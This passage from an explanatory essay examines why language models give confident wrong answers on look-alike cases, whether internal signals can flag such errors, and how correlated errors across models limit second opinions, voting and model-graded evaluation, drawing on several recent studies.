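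The Karpathy example suggests how a look-alike case could fail to trigger the model's default refusal. A heart attack, a clot-dissolving drug and a torn aorta are all familiar, so a refusal that responds to unfamiliar things would stay off, though Anthropic didn't test this. The example isn't itself a look-alike case, because the model may have had no information about Karpathy's papers and so might have failed a knowledge check.

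The account is also incomplete. Turning on the "unknown name" signals wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the natural signals. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours to analyse.

### Whether an internal signal could serve as a warning

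A model's familiarity with a subject is easy to detect but is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish language models on famous, obscure and invented names. A measure of how concentrated the network's activity was, taken before the model answered, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00.

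Yet of 42 famous athletes, the smallest model described none correctly in all five of its attempts, and the largest described only 19. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6 and 33. The familiarity measure did little to distinguish right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones. Agreement between repeated answers distinguished them better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. The models also made almost no use of the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they declined to answer twice and hedged once.

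A signal that separated recall from reasoning would be more useful, because it might show that a model was repeating a stored answer. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported such a signal in four families of small open models. They averaged each model's internal activity separately on questions that need reasoning and questions that need recall, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question, and strengthening it improved the models' accuracy on reasoning tasks.

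Later work gives reasons for caution. In another small model, Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a direction that perfectly separated reasoning questions from factual ones. But a program given only the words in the questions did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.991. The direction also shifted a great deal after further training, so a detector built for one version of a model might need rebuilding for the next.

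Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a detector that identified three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance once they removed information about which dataset each question came from. Each dataset supplied exactly one kind of reasoning, so removing that information necessarily removed whatever distinguished the kinds of reasoning too. The original accuracy is therefore no evidence of a reasoning signal, but the drop to chance doesn't prove that there was none.

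Recall and reasoning may not be separate processes. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had learned to add but had also memorised some wrong sums. The models produced the memorised answers using the same computations as correct addition, with small adjustments.

In a fairer trial, testers would use only look-alike cases and check whether the signal differs between correct answers and those where the resemblance misled the model. All the questions would have the same form, so differences in vocabulary or format couldn't explain the result. The signal would also have to work on cases whose decisive features its builders hadn't used. Until a signal passes such a trial, a low reading shouldn't reassure anyone. Most testers couldn't run the trial on a commercial model because they can't see the model's internal activity.

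### Where training provides valid cues and clear feedback

Kahneman and Klein held that skilled intuition requires valid cues and long practice with quick, clear feedback. A language model gets more practice than any person could. In its initial training, it predicts the next piece of a text and gets immediate feedback from the actual text. But that feedback is based on what somebody wrote, which may differ from what was true or, in a medical case, what later happened to the patient. Developers can add better feedback afterwards in fields where a program can check the result.

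| Field | Valid cues | Feedback that training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, everything is on the board | Immediate and exact, for positions that arise in practice games |
| Mathematics and programming | Yes | Immediate, where an answer key, proof checker or software test covers the case |
| Medical diagnosis | Mostly | Written cases and recorded diagnoses, some of them wrong |
| Choosing job applicants | Weak | Late, and missing for applicants who weren't hired |
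| Long-term political forecasting | Almost none | Years later |

Kahneman and Klein cite a review that reached a similar ordering for people. It found real expertise among chess masters, mathematicians and accountants, and poor performance among personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Physicians appeared on both lists, depending on the task.

Even in Go, the conditions can fail to hold for one kind of position. KataGo misjudged rings of stones, which seldom came up in its practice games.

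Feedback from human raters has a different weakness. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and a rater who makes the same false match as the model will reward the wrong answer. The feedback then reinforces the error, as it did for the physician with the typhoid hunches.

A look-alike test makes little sense for the fields at the bottom of the table. Nobody can write a fair case about an election ten years away, for example, because no detail settles the right answer. A model may still beat experts in these fields, since statistical methods can pick up weak cues and apply them consistently, but we would have to test its confidence in a different way.

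### Differences that change the test

People can miss items that models get right, and the reverse, as happened in the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues. Having practitioners answer the test cases can therefore show that the cases are fair, but not how difficult they will be for a model. A model's skill is also not a reliable guide to whether it will make these errors. Stronger chess players resisted the familiar checkmate, but the evidence is mixed on whether stronger models avoid familiar answers that are wrong.

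A model without a memory of earlier conversations is in one way much easier to test than a person, because it can take every version of a case separately, in any order, as often as the budget allows. A person who has seen the look-alike case will still remember it during the knowledge check.

Repeating the same question is of limited use to a tester. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted confident errors by whether any rewording of the question, or any change of settings that added no information, produced the right answer. They call an error that can be corrected this way a "semantic illusion", after the question about Moses and the ark. When they varied the settings that control randomness, one model repeated its exact text only 34% of the time, but its errors received the same classification 85% of the time. They recommend trying about ten rewordings.

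However, a right answer to one rewording is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. A model that guesses right 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries. Requiring several right answers, or using a proper knowledge check, is safer. Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing made-up answers, and found that the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. A method can therefore look effective because it catches mistakes that readers would have caught anyway.

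### When models make the same mistake

Asking a second copy of a model is a less useful precaution than asking a second doctor, because the copy has the same prototypes and will usually make the same false match. Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also make it risky to use one model to grade another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the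 same error.

More recent studies have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Some of this agreement would occur among people too, since test writers make wrong options tempting. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They then scored the remaining shared errors among 38 models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose writing was least alike scored lower than pairs whose writing was most alike (0.086 versus 0.167), but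 they still failed together more often than chance. Part of the remaining overlap may come from questions that are hard for every model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, so a high correlation doesn't prove shared reasoning. The human figures also come from other research. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that some apparently shared errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model. This is another reason to shuffle the options.

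*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is the most useful of these studies for anyone choosing a second model. It tested models on judging which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as among Google's Gemini models (0.40), but at only 0.07 between a leading model and an openly released one.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a formula for how such correlations affect a vote. If n models have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. The table applies this formula to five models. Its last column gives the chance that a look-alike that has trapped one model also traps a second, which is 0.25 + 0.75ρ if each model has a trap rate of 25%.

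| Correlation between errors | Independent votes from five models | Second model also trapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 5 | 25% |
| 0.07 (a leading and an open model) | 3.9 | 30% |
| 0.42 (leading models from different companies) | 1.9 | 57% |
| 1 (identical copies) | 1 | 100% |

These correlations come from ordinary questions, and correlations on look-alikes could well be higher. Two models trapped by the same look-alike also give the same answer by definition, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error. A tester can measure the overlap directly by giving both models the same pairs and counting the look-alikes that trap both.

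The model whose errors correlate least with the tested system's isn't necessarily the best reviewer, since a weak model adds errors of its own. A practitioner may be a better choice. Professionals who trained together also share prototypes, but people did well on the altered riddles that models failed.

### What carries over from research on people

The experimental designs transfer best from studies of people to tests of AI systems, because they work whatever causes the error. Using a matched control, checking for the relevant knowledge and hiding the test's purpose are as useful for testing a language model as for testing a chess master. The same is true of the finding that people who know the answer misjudge how many others will miss it.

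Other findings are good hypotheses to test in AI systems. Physicians gained more from learning which findings separate similar diseases than from general courses on bias. Models may be similar, since on the Chinese altered problems they gained more from five solved examples than from a general warning. Chess players were also more likely to stick with a familiar move when it was second best than when it was a blunder, so an AI test might include look-alikes whose usual answer fails only several steps later.

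Human trap rates, the drop in a resident's confidence after an error, the benefit of greater skill and the value of a second opinion depend on how people learn and what they share with their colleagues, so a tester has to measure the equivalents on the AI system itself. The tester also needs to repeat the measurements after each major update, because training can remove one false match and leave a similar one in place, as it did with KataGo's rings.
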